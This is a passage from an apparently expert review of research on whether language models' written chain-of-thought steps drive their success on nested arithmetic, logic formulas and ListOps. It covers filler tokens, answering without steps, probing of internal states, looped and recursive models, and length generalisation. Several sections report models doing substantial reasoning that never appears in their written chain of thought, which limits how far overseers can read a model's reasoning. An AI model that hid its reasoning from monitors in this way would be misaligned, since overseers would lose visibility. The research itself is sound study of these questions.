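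This result is good evidence of a bias towards frequent answers and against pure recall. A model can hardly produce improbable text by guessing common phrases, so o1-preview's 47% accuracy on such text must come from something like a decoding procedure, which it carried out less reliably when the text was improbable. McCoy and colleagues think the bias could arise while the model writes its chain of thought, or when it chooses between several possible chains.

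A bias towards common numbers can have little effect on the final answer in ListOps, because every answer is a single digit. It can have more effect in arithmetic, where one could test for it by comparing formulas that come to common numbers, such as 10 or 50, with formulas of the same size that come to rarer ones, such as -83.

McCoy and colleagues then varied how common the task was. They used five pairs of tasks, each with one version that is common on the internet and one that is rare. For example, one pair was sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, and another was forming an acronym from the words' first or second letters. The older models did much worse on at least some of the rare versions, while o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions.

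If o1-preview does equally well on common and rare versions of a task, it could have a general procedure, or the task could be too easy to show a difference. Researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With ciphers, it did equally well on a shift of 13 (common online) and a shift of 12 (rare) when the hidden text was likely, but better on 13 when the text was unlikely.

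Neither pair is perfectly matched, though. Someone might sort words into reverse order by sorting them normally and then reversing the list, which takes an extra step. Shifting by 13 gives the same result in either direction because the alphabet has 26 letters, so a model that mixes up encoding and decoding will be right with a shift of 13 and wrong with a shift of 12, however often it has seen either.

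*MemoReason* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests that replace real facts with invented ones. If the familiar and unfamiliar conditions use different questions, any gap in performance may come from the questions. The paper therefore keeps the task fixed and changes only how familiar the names are. Generated formulas make this matching easy, since the same tree of operations can be written with familiar symbols in one version and new ones in the other.

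The number of reasoning tokens is a second measure of difficulty, and it can separate two conditions when accuracy is too high to do so. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare one. It also used far more tokens on the rare version of the ciphers. For the other three pairs, the token counts were almost identical.

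### Other controls

With generated formulas, the experimenter can also change the depth while keeping the number of operations fixed. Seven two-operand operations can form a balanced tree with a nesting depth of three or a single chain with a depth of seven, and both contain eight plain numbers. If a model succeeds on one and fails on the other, the number of operations can't explain the difference. The test still can't show whether the model succeeded because it had a general procedure or because formulas of that shape were common in its training data.

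Asking the same model to answer directly, without writing any steps, also helps. If it gets a formula right, it has either stored the answer or calculated it within a forward pass. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes this problem for school mathematics, where models sometimes answered correctly even with the whole chain of thought removed. The proposed check is to edit the question. If the edit changes the meaning, a model that has memorised the old answer will tend to repeat it, while a model that calculates should change its answer. If the edit only rephrases the question, a model that calculates should still be right. For formulas, the first kind of edit could be swapping a digit so that the result changes, and the second could be adding a redundant pair of brackets.

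The experimenter should also switch off code execution, or a high score may only reflect the interpreter. Switching it off does not test for memorisation, but comparing results with and without it can help show where errors come from. When Długosz and colleagues asked models for a Python function and ran it, large numbers no longer had a significant effect on accuracy, which suggests that the errors with large numbers came from the calculations and not from the plan.

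Finally, evaluations should score the intermediate values as well as the answer. On ListOps, a model with faulty working can still reach the right digit by luck or by one of the shortcuts above. The intermediate values also show what kind of mistake a model makes. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) includes arithmetic with invented operators, such as one that subtracts when the product of the two numbers is positive and adds otherwise. In one problem, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly explained how two such operators combine, then left out one of the operations. Scoring only the final answer would not distinguish this mistake from a failure to understand the rule. Written steps can also be misleading if the model did not use them to reach its answer.

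## Is it the written steps that do the work?

A model that writes out a reduction gains several things at once. It has intermediate results to reread, and it runs many more forward passes before it answers. If it samples several chains, it also gets several attempts, and a reasoning model has had extra training besides. Any of these could raise its score on nested expressions, but they predict different results:

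| Possible source of the gain | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the steps | A wrong intermediate value leads to a wrong answer | Alter or delete steps |
| The extra forward passes | Meaningless text of the same length helps about as much | Replace the steps with filler |
| Several attempts | Many short chains do as well as one long one | Trade length against number of chains |
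| The training | Models that write the same kind of steps still differ, and a better-trained model keeps some of its lead without steps | Fix the format and change the training, or switch the reasoning off |

More than one of these can be true, so the tests have to show how much each contributes.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are text placed between the question and the answer that carries no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The network runs every layer at each filler position, and the answer position can use the results, so filler allows more parallel computation. It doesn't add serial depth as written steps do, because the next token is another dot or number, whatever the last layer computed.

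*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers could use dots in place of a chain of thought to solve two hard algorithmic problems that they couldn't solve by answering directly. The models learned this only with specific, dense supervision, and ordinary models of the time seemed unable to do it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which commercial models gained nothing from periods in place of their reasoning.

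Later models do gain. In December 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested 17 models on generated arithmetic with 5 to 7 nested operations and integers from -99 to 99. The models saw ten solved examples and had to answer immediately. He compared a plain question with one followed by the numbers 1 to 100, and with one that appeared ten times in a row:

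| Model | Plain question | Counting to 100 | Question ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

The differences for the first three models are small enough to be chance. For Opus 4.5 they are not.

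Filler tokens raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on 907 fairly easy competition problems from 45.2% to 51.1%. The gain came from the tokens themselves, not from the prompt's promise of extra space. When Greenblatt told the model that filler was coming and then left it out, accuracy was only 45.8%.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that the position of filler words matters too. On similar nested arithmetic, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.8% to 52.5% when the word "pause" was repeated many times after the question, but it scored 44.2% when the same words came before the question. This fits the idea that the network uses the extra words to work on the problem, since it can't start until it has read the question.

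Computation at the filler positions can explain at most part of the gain, though. In one experiment with the open model Qwen3-235B, researchers blocked those positions from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. The model still scored 60.7% on multiplication, against 60.9% without the block and 57.3% with no filler. The blocked positions can't have been computing the answer without access to the question, so some of the gain must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the way extra tokens shift the network's attention. The choice of filler also matters far more than it would if only computation counted. When the filler was lists of animal names, a related model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from 90.6% to zero on multiplication because it wrote at length instead of giving short answers.

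Even where filler helps, it accounts for little of the benefit of reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when allowed 12,000 reasoning tokens. Counting to 300 raised its score by only 6 points, compared with about 45 for reasoning. Longer counts didn't close the gap, as the model scored 51.5% when counting to 1,000 and 50.2% when counting to 3,000. Differences in training can't explain the gap, because the same model answered every time, with its reasoning on or off.

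### What recent models solve without steps

The first column of that table shows that performance without written steps has improved. GPT-4o, the model researchers most often compared with o1-preview, solved 15% of these expressions without written steps. Opus 4.5, released about a year and a half later, solved 47%. When Baherwani and colleagues ran much the same test in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%, along with 98.5% of multiplications of two four-digit numbers.

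The GPT-5.5 result needs checking because some models write out reasoning even when told not to. The researchers discarded those answers, which can inflate a model's score if it reasons mainly on the hard problems. This is a serious problem for Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy rose from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler. It wrote out reasoning about 90% of the time in that condition, so the 91.7% is based on only about 10% of its answers. The problem looks small for GPT-5.5, because its published margins of error are what one would expect if nearly all 1,000 answers counted.

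The company's servers may also have done some hidden reasoning anyway. GPT-5.2 had scored only 23% on the arithmetic and 33% on the multiplication, and outsiders can't inspect how a provider runs its models. But other evidence also suggests that recent models can solve hard problems without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, succeeds half the time without written reasoning on tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly the whole test suite, including much of the part that requires serial reasoning.

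These results don't contradict the theorems about direct answering, since a modern network easily has enough layers to evaluate an expression with seven operations. But they do mean that small formulas can no longer show whether written steps help the strongest models. They also support the training explanation, because something that changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 greatly improved answers on nested arithmetic without any visible steps. Some of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 could have had the same source.

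### Reading and altering intermediate results

If a model can evaluate an expression without writing anything, does it go through the same steps internally? Brauer and colleagues looked for them in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks is a nested expression in disguise. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab - 21, what is 3da - 79? The values depend on each other in a single line:

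```
2 × 51 = 102
102 - 21 = 81
3 × 81 = 243
243 - 79 = 164
```

With no written steps, DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these problems, and adding filler raised that to 61%. The gain is surprising if filler only helps with parallel work, because none of the operations in these problems can be done in parallel. But the network has enough layers to do four operations in sequence, so the extra positions may have made each one more reliable without adding serial depth.

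The researchers then applied the logit lens, which converts the network's internal state at a given layer into the token it would predict, to 500 problems under each of three conditions. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another through the layers, all at the position where the answer was due. With 25 dots of filler, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote its reasoning out, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to give the model more room for the same single-pass calculation, while a chain of thought organises the calculation differently.

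Researchers can sometimes read a value out of a network that the network doesn't use. To test whether the model used the internal states at the filler dots, they copied those states from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but different starting values. The answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other problem's answer. Even though most of the changed answers didn't match the other problem's, the swap moved that answer from about 236th to about 15th among the model's candidates, so the model was relying partly on the states at the dots.

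The same kind of test on written steps would be much easier to run. Take the reduction of (12+(3-(4+5))) and change one line before the model continues:

```
(12+(3-(4+5)))
(12+(3-8))        altered: 4+5 is 9
```

A model that relies on its written steps should now answer 7, while one that works out the result some other way should answer 6. A model that checks its work might notice the error and also answer 6, so the experimenter would have to read the rest of the chain to tell these last two cases apart. Deleting a line instead would show whether the model can do two operations in one step.

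No published study seems to have altered a large model's written steps on nested expressions to see whether its answers change. The nearest evidence comes from a much smaller model. According to Brauer and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on synthetic tasks and found that the written intermediate values causally affected its answers. Feng and colleagues found that small transformers learned well from solutions that contained mistakes. This shows that the learning was robust, but not that the trained models depended on any particular step.

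### The order of the steps

A standard language model writes from left to right, so it computes its steps in the order they appear. A masked diffusion model starts with a blank answer and can fill in the positions in any order, usually beginning with the one it is most confident about. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) used such models to test whether the order of filling matters.

For ListOps, their model had to write the value of every operation, not just the final answer. Here is one of their examples:

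```
SUMMOD(MAX(MIN(2,5),7), MIN(3,8))     answer: 2 7 3 0
```

The four digits are the values of the first MIN, the MAX, the second MIN and the whole expression, and an answer counts as correct only if all four are right. The researchers trained a small transformer with 11.9 million parameters on 200,000 expressions nested one to five levels deep. They then compared filling in the digits in order of confidence with filling in all the inner operations before the outer ones that depend on them.

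They also trained the model on the same data in three ways. Standard training blanks out positions at random. PAPL gives extra weight to positions that are already easy for the model. PUMA trains on partly filled answers, using the model's confidence to choose which positions to reveal first.

| Training | Depth 5, by confidence | Depth 5, inner first | Depth 6, by confidence | Depth 6, inner first |
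|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| PAPL | 46.6% | 47.8% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| PUMA | 83.0% | 78.2% | 20.3% | 18.3% |

The order made almost no difference, though for PUMA inner-first was slightly worse. Training mattered much more. All three models wrote out the same intermediate values in the same format, but at depth five one was nearly perfect and another got fewer than half right. Writing out the steps is therefore not enough; the model must also have learned to compute each one reliably. At depth six, one level beyond the training data, even the best model failed two times out of three.

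The order in which a model fills in its answer matters more when one result depends on a long run of others. In adding two long numbers, a column whose digits sum to nine passes on whatever carry it receives, so a carry can travel through dozens of columns. Kim and No gave a large pretrained diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, 200 additions, each with 28 such columns in a row. It got all 200 right when it started from the units digit, and 183 when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first. Most of the failures had a wrong digit just above the run, where the model had guessed the carry with high confidence before filling in the columns the carry came from.

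One possible reason the same thing didn't happen in ListOps is that the model was usually most confident about the inner operations anyway, so the two orders were nearly the same. Another is that the model's eight layers could work out five levels of nesting internally, without the written inner values. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every model in it wrote out the intermediate values. A version trained to give only the final digit would have shown how much the written values contributed.

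### Serial steps without text

Complexity theory implies that a network with a fixed number of layers needs more serial depth to evaluate large enough formulas. The network could get that depth by writing out intermediate steps or by running its layers again.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, built a transformer that does this. It has one block of layers, which it applies to its internal state over and over, and the user chooses how many times. It writes nothing until the end. One task was to evaluate nested Boolean expressions such as this one, where ! means NOT, & means AND and | means OR:

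```
!((T&F)|(!(T|F)))
```

The model trained on nesting depths of one to eight with 4 to 16 repetitions, and received feedback only on the final answer. Its accuracy rose with more repetitions and, given enough of them, stayed above 90% up to depth 14.

So a network can learn to evaluate nested formulas, including ones deeper than any it trained on, without producing intermediate tokens. That weakens the claim that a model needs to write out its steps, but not the claim that it needs serial steps. Each repetition of the layers is a serial step, just as each written token is, and accuracy fell when the layers were repeated fewer times.

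Chen's Boolean results don't prove that extra serial steps are needed either. An ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers and about six times as many parameters averaged 97% on the deeper expressions, compared with 95% for the repeating model. The need for repetition is clear only in another of his tasks, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of arrows. After training on paths of one to five arrows, the repeating model solved paths of up to eight, while the ordinary transformer was at chance from eight onwards. But Chen had restricted the repeating model so that information could move along only one arrow per repetition, which builds the need for serial steps into the design.

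Accuracy of 90% at depth 14 may also be less impressive than it sounds. As with the logic formulas that o1-preview received, "T or anything" is T, so large parts of a Boolean expression often don't matter. In an expression that nests on one side only, with a random T or F as the other operand at each level, that operand settles the level's result half the time. A model that evaluated the outermost three levels of such an expression and guessed the rest would be right about 94% of the time at any depth. Unless the generator screens out such cases, the test can't distinguish a model that evaluates 14 levels from one that evaluates a few. ListOps with SUM_MOD would be a better test, because every nonzero operand of a sum affects its last digit.

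Chen also found that feedback at every step can hurt performance. When he scored the model's answers on the path task after each repetition instead of only after the last, it got 65% right on paths of twelve arrows after a single repetition. Information had travelled along only one arrow by then, so without statistical shortcuts the model could have done no better than guess. On longer paths, it did worse than the model with feedback only at the end. Training on worked solutions is different because it supplies the correct intermediate values, whereas this model was scored on its final answer before it had enough information to work it out.

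### One long chain or many short ones

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Let Me Think!* that, for some problems, it makes a very large difference whether a model spends its tokens on one chain or splits them across several. This is evidence against the remaining explanation, that a model gains from having several attempts. If that were right, 10,000 tokens should work equally well in one chain or in ten.

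Their problem is also about paths. The model gets a list of connections, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination the starting point connects to. Guessing is right half the time. They proved that a single chain of thought can solve the problem if the chain's length grows polynomially with the size of the network. A majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing on large problems. This second result assumes that constant-depth circuits with majority gates (the class TC0) can't solve everything that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory.

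A transformer that writes only a constant number of tokens is still a TC0 computation. Taking a vote over many such chains adds one more majority gate, so the combined computation is also in TC0, as long as the number of chains grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Assuming TC0 and NC1 differ, the same reasoning should apply to nested Boolean formulas and ListOps, so no vote over polynomially many constant-length chains can evaluate every formula reliably.

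In a second result, the connections form two separate lines of length L, and each step of reasoning can look up the neighbours of one point. A chain with L - 1 lookups always finds the answer. A chain with (L - 2)/2 lookups or fewer is right exactly half the time, because it can't have followed a line from one end to the other, so a vote among a thousand such chains is no better than a single chain. Some networks with many forks fall in between. Each short chain is very slightly better than a guess, and the number of chains needed grows exponentially with the number of forks.

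The lookup model is a simplification, since a real transformer can examine many connections in one pass. But the paper's experiments showed the same pattern, both in small transformers trained for the task and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Over part of the range, shortening the chains slightly meant sampling many more of them to reach the same accuracy.

For nested expressions, this suggests a threshold in chain length. A model that has to stop halfway through a reduction can only guess the rest, and voting picks the most common guess. Once the chains are long enough to finish, their errors are mostly slips that differ from chain to chain, and voting can remove them. This fits the modest gains GPT-4 made from voting over five complete chains, and the very small gain GPT-4o made on the AIME from 64 attempts. So a fair test of o1-preview against an older model would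 have to give both the same number of tokens and vary how those tokens were split across chains, which was impossible because o1-preview's reasoning was hidden.

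## Do models that learn from short examples handle deeper expressions?

OpenAI never disclosed o1-preview's training data, so nobody outside the company can tell which expressions were deeper than any the model had seen. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the examples themselves, either in the prompt or in their own training set, limiting them to a chosen size, and testing the model on slightly larger expressions.

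### Examples in the prompt

In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues used two symbolic tasks to test whether models could solve longer problems than the examples in their prompts. In last-letter concatenation, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to determine whether it is still heads up. With a few worked examples in the prompt, large models also solved longer names and longer series of flips than the examples contained, though less accurately than cases of the examples' length.

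Longer inputs aren't more deeply nested in either task. A model can look up the letters in any order, and the worked example for the coin task counts the flips and checks whether the number is odd. Success on longer inputs therefore doesn't show that a model can carry a result through many levels of brackets.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, asked whether worked examples teach a model a procedure at all. Their problems came from Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a planner rearranges lettered blocks. In the simplest version every block starts on the table, and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems asked for three to 20. These are GPT-4's results on 261 such problems:

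| Prompt | Problems it should help with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Any | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any | 5.0% |
| Solved examples without working | Any Blocksworld problem | 6.1% |
| Example that justifies every move | Any planning problem | 6.9% |
| Take every stack apart, then rebuild | Any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% |
| Stack the blocks one by one from the table | Only this simple version | 59.3% |

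Stechly and colleagues reasoned that a model that learns procedures should do as well with a general method as with a narrow one, and they concluded that no other prompt came close to the narrowest one's score. But in their GPT-4 results, the rebuilding method, which applies to every Blocksworld problem, produced most of the gain. It also raised GPT-4-Turbo from 19.1% to 37.1% and Claude 3 Opus from 10.0% to 37.1%.

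Size had a clearer effect. Accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew larger than those in the examples, and self-consistency made the drop worse. GPT-4-Turbo failed in similar ways on enlarged versions of the coin-flip, last-letter and multi-step arithmetic tasks. Stechly and colleagues attribute this to pattern matching, but occasional mistakes could produce much the same decline, as with GPT-4's scores on nested formulas.

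### Training on worked steps

A prompt has room for only a few examples, so a model might fail because it has seen too few. To rule this out, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering nearly every product up to a size limit, such as three digits by three or four digits by two. One version learned from questions and answers alone. Another learned from scratchpads, which show the steps of long multiplication, including the one-digit products, carries and sums.

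Both versions were almost perfect on new problems of the sizes they were trained on, but both failed on larger ones, and the scratchpad version failed completely. Training for much longer, which cost $50,000 for the first version and $40,000 for the second, did not improve results on the larger problems.

To explain this, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph, with arrows from each operation's inputs to its result. For 7 × 49, one branch computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, and another computes 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the carry. They proposed that the models match pieces of these graphs to pieces from training and string them together, without learning the rule for the whole calculation. The models could memorise single operations but failed to combine them. Partly correct answers could also come from surface patterns. For instance, the last digit of a product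 depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on such problems. GPT-5.5 gets nearly all products of two four-digit numbers right without written steps, so multiplication at these sizes no longer supports their suggestion. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can solve larger problems than it trained on, because it may have trained on many products that size.

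Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, found that models trained only on answers were nearly perfect on familiar problems, but their accuracy fell sharply on new combinations, even after more than ten million examples. Among models that learned from written steps, the size of the steps also mattered.

Written steps don't reliably fix the problem for deep expressions, though. According to *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, general-purpose models struggled with deeply nested logic even with further training, chain-of-thought reasoning or self-reflection, because small errors spread through the chain. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) found cases where models trained on reasoning traces did worse on the deepest problems than models trained to predict the answer directly, although the traces helped on broad tasks.

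### Separating depth from length

He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, varied nesting depth and the number of operations separately. A small transformer of the GPT-2 type learned to evaluate Boolean expressions with at most five operations. It wrote no steps, and for each expression it only had to choose between true and false. These are its accuracies by nesting depth and number of operations:

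| Nesting depth | 5 operations | 6 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 57% | 62% | 56% |
| 6 | – | 64% | 54% | 54% | 58% |
| 7 | – | – | 48% | 51% | 52% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Among expressions with the same number of operations, the deeper ones were harder. The study reports an average correlation of -0.92 between accuracy and depth, compared with -0.21 between accuracy and length, and concludes that depth is a much greater challenge than length.

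The correlation understates the effect of length. At depth four, accuracy fell 14 points when expressions had one more operation than in training, and another 16 points when they had two more. After that, accuracy varied without a trend, which is why the correlation is so weak. The model did badly on any expression larger than its training examples, and depth lowered its accuracy further.

The study's explanation is that each layer resolves one level of nesting, so a transformer can't handle more levels than it has layers. The correct value of a deeper expression did appear in later layers, which supports this. But versions with four and eight layers differed by less than one percentage point at every depth up to ten. If the number of layers were the limit, the eight-layer version should have handled deeper expressions. It seems more likely that neither version learned a procedure that works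 beyond the training depth.

The study's alternative to the direct model works in explicit steps. One small network marks the leaf operations, another replaces each with its value and copies the surrounding text, and the loop repeats until a single value is left. After training on depths up to five, this system scored 66.7% at depth 12, compared with 51.8% for the direct model. If an error in any pass leaves the final answer with a 50% chance of being right, a score of 66.7% corresponds to getting each of the 12 passes right about 91% of the time.

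Even with a loop, accuracy fell to zero by depth eight when one network had to rewrite the whole expression on every pass, with no separate locating step.

### A fresh context for each sub-expression

By the time a model using a standard chain of thought reaches the outermost operation, its context contains every intermediate value and finished sub-problem, most of which it no longer needs. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proposed a model that works on each sub-problem in a separate context and passes back only the answer. They proved that any computable problem can be split so that each piece requires exponentially less context than a standard chain of thought.

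That result concerns what such models can compute. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, studied what they learn. One of their expressions is add(square(double(2)), 1), where every result keeps only its last digit:

```
Ordinary chain: one text
  add(square(double(2)), 1)
  double(2) = 4
  square(4) = 6              16, last digit 6
  add(6, 1) = 7

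Recursive model: one text per sub-expression
  A: add(square(double(2)), 1)     gets 6 back from B, answers 7
  B: square(double(2))             gets 4 back from C, answers 6
  C: double(2)                     answers 4
```

The same network generates all three recursive texts. When it generates the final 7 in text A, its input includes the expression and the 6 but not the 4, which appears only in texts B and C.

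The researchers trained two six-layer transformers on the same expressions, one on ordinary chains and one on recursive texts. The written expressions nested at most three levels deep, but some of the functions call themselves, so a short expression could unfold into a very long calculation. Training used only calculations whose full trace had at most 595 tokens. Both models reached at least 99% on new calculations within that limit, and then received longer ones:

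| Length relative to the training limit | Ordinary chain | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 times | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

On calculations only 50% longer than the training limit, the ordinary chain-of-thought model did little better than guessing a digit. In a parallel test, the models trained on calculations up to ten levels deep and were then given deeper ones. The ordinary model got steadily worse with depth, while the recursive model stayed accurate.

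Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts. A model that sees the whole text can fit its training data with a rule that uses irrelevant parts of the text, and the rule breaks when those parts change. But the results of their length test also have a simpler explanation. Both networks used a separately learned label for each position in the text, and a network that trains only on short texts never learns the labels for positions far beyond them. The recursive model rarely needs such positions because its texts stay short. The sudden collapse just past the training limit may therefore be due more to the position labels than to shortcuts.

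Their experiments with planted shortcuts are better evidence. One used the expression add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long sub-calculation with value z. In training, the researchers always chose Y so that the answer equalled z, which meant a model could get every example right by copying z from the middle of its text. For example, if z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 1, and Y is 2, so the answer is 3. At test time Y was random. If z is 3 and Y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but a model that copies z still answers 3.

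The ordinary chain gave the copied value in 92.7% of the test cases and the right answer in 7.0%. The recursive model, which has no access to z when it does the final addition, was right in 87.3%. Across six such experiments, the ordinary chain scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model between 86% and 99.7%. In all six, the ordinary chain had been at least 99.7% accurate on problems like those in training. A model can therefore score high on familiar expressions without computing its steps from the right inputs.

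Real training data doesn't necessarily contain shortcuts this neat, but ListOps has a similar one, since the answer to a MIN or MAX list is always one of the values in the list.

An ordinary chain can still express the right procedure. Yang and colleagues proved that a standard transformer can imitate the recursive model with a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. On new problems of the same kind as the training examples, the ordinary chain also caught up with the recursive model once it had enough data. But several rules fit the same examples, and training may settle on a simpler one that is wrong on other problems.

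### A proof that training can find the right rule

Training sometimes produces a rule that also works on problems longer than those in the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for state tracking, where a model starts from a given state, applies a list of actions in order and writes down the state after each. A nested expression that branches on only one side, such as (12+(3-(4+5))), has this form.

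Their transformer has a single layer and no position labels, and it learns by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. How far it generalises depends on the actions:

- Turning a hand on a clock face with six positions. Exactly one turn leads from any position to any other. After training on problems of a fixed short length, the network solves much longer ones, up to length dᶜ, where d is the greatest length in their setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1.
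- Shuffling five cups and following the one that hides a ball. There are 120 shuffles, and 24 of them move the ball from any given place to any other. Here the network generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length.

The difference comes from attention. At each step the network has to retrieve the current state and the next action from the text. With the clock, training makes attention concentrate sharply on those two items. With the cups, some of the attention goes to irrelevant items, and a longer text contains more of them.

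Huang and colleagues also proved that a network can get past the limit by repeatedly solving problems twice as long as those it trained on, then training on its own written solutions. Going from length 8 to length 1,024 takes seven doublings. In their experiments, performance on the cup problem matched performance on the clock problem after several rounds.

Feng and colleagues set their network's weights by hand, which left open whether training could find a solution. Huang and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing that training on written steps can find one for tracking shuffled objects. With five or more objects, this task is as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas, so the limit on direct answering also applies to it, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

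But the theorem doesn't cover ListOps. The theorem's actions are reversible, while some ListOps operations are not. For example, the MIN of any digit and 0 is 0, so the original digit can't be recovered. The theorem's problems are also single chains of steps, so the network never has to store one result while it works on another branch. The theorem also doesn't cover large pretrained models, which have many layers and position labels.

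### Learning skills separately and combining them

Reinforcement learning, which was used to train o1-preview, could help if it taught a model skills that it can then combine freely. Sun, Hu and colleagues tested this with *OMEGA*, a 2025 set of generated mathematics problems. For each test, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 1,000 problems.

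Training on the two easiest levels of a problem type often improved the model's accuracy on harder levels too. On logic-grid puzzles, its accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained difficulty and to 83% on harder puzzles. But on the hardest problems about greatest common divisors, the model solved 3% before training and 3% afterward, whether it trained on levels one and two or on levels one to four.

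Training was less effective at teaching the model to combine skills. Sun and colleagues trained it on two kinds of problem separately, then tested it on problems that required both. For example, after practising common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it had to find the common divisor of two polynomials. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%, while accuracy on the combinations typically rose by less than six points. In follow-up tests, accuracy rose by 7.5 to 15 points with the original pairings, but by less or not at all when the researchers replaced one or both skills with less related ones.

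The small gains on OMEGA's combinations are weak evidence that a model trained on MIN and SM separately would fail on a MIN list that contains an SM list. Some of the combinations included a skill the model had barely learned, counting pattern matches in random words, which improved only from 6% to 16%. The model therefore had little chance of combining it with another skill. OMEGA also requires the model to discover how two skills fit together, whereas the brackets in a nested expression already specify this, and the value of one operation becomes an operand of the next.

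### When is a step familiar?

In most of these results, models generalize to larger problems when the text they use for each step still resembles what they used for a step in training.

The recursive model is the most direct example. Its text for double(2) is the same whether that sub-expression is nested two levels deep or 20, so greater depth only means more texts of a familiar kind. Yang and colleagues prove that if a model's prediction depends only on the current text, and is correct for that text in training, it stays correct wherever the same text appears in a larger problem. The guarantee does not cover new texts, and the model's errors are consistent with that limit. On calculations more than five times the training length, some individual texts were longer than any in training. Excluding those cases raised accuracy from 76.4% to 85.0%.

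Slips could account for the remaining errors, since a calculation that long takes hundreds of recursive texts.

In a reduction, adding 4 and 5 is the same at any depth, but copying the rest of the line becomes unfamiliar as the line grows, because the network has to find the matching token one whole line back. A fully bracketed expression with two operands per operation has 61 symbols for 15 operations, 73 for 18 and 253 for 63. The small increase from 61 to 73 may be why the small transformers of Feng and colleagues could handle 18 operators after training on up to 15.

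If this account is right, depth should matter less than how much text each step requires. A recursive model trained on ListOps lists with at most five operands, nested up to three levels, should handle lists of five operands nested 12 levels deep, apart from occasional errors, but do worse on a single flat list of 15. An ordinary chain that recopies every line should do badly on both. This experiment is easy to run with generated expressions, but it works only on models whose training examples the experimenter knows.

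## Do current reasoning models still fail as expressions get deeper?

Current reasoning models still fail as expressions get deeper if the added depth creates enough extra work and the models have to do all of it in text. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 get small nested expressions right nearly every time, but their accuracy falls on proofs and puzzles that take hundreds or thousands of steps.

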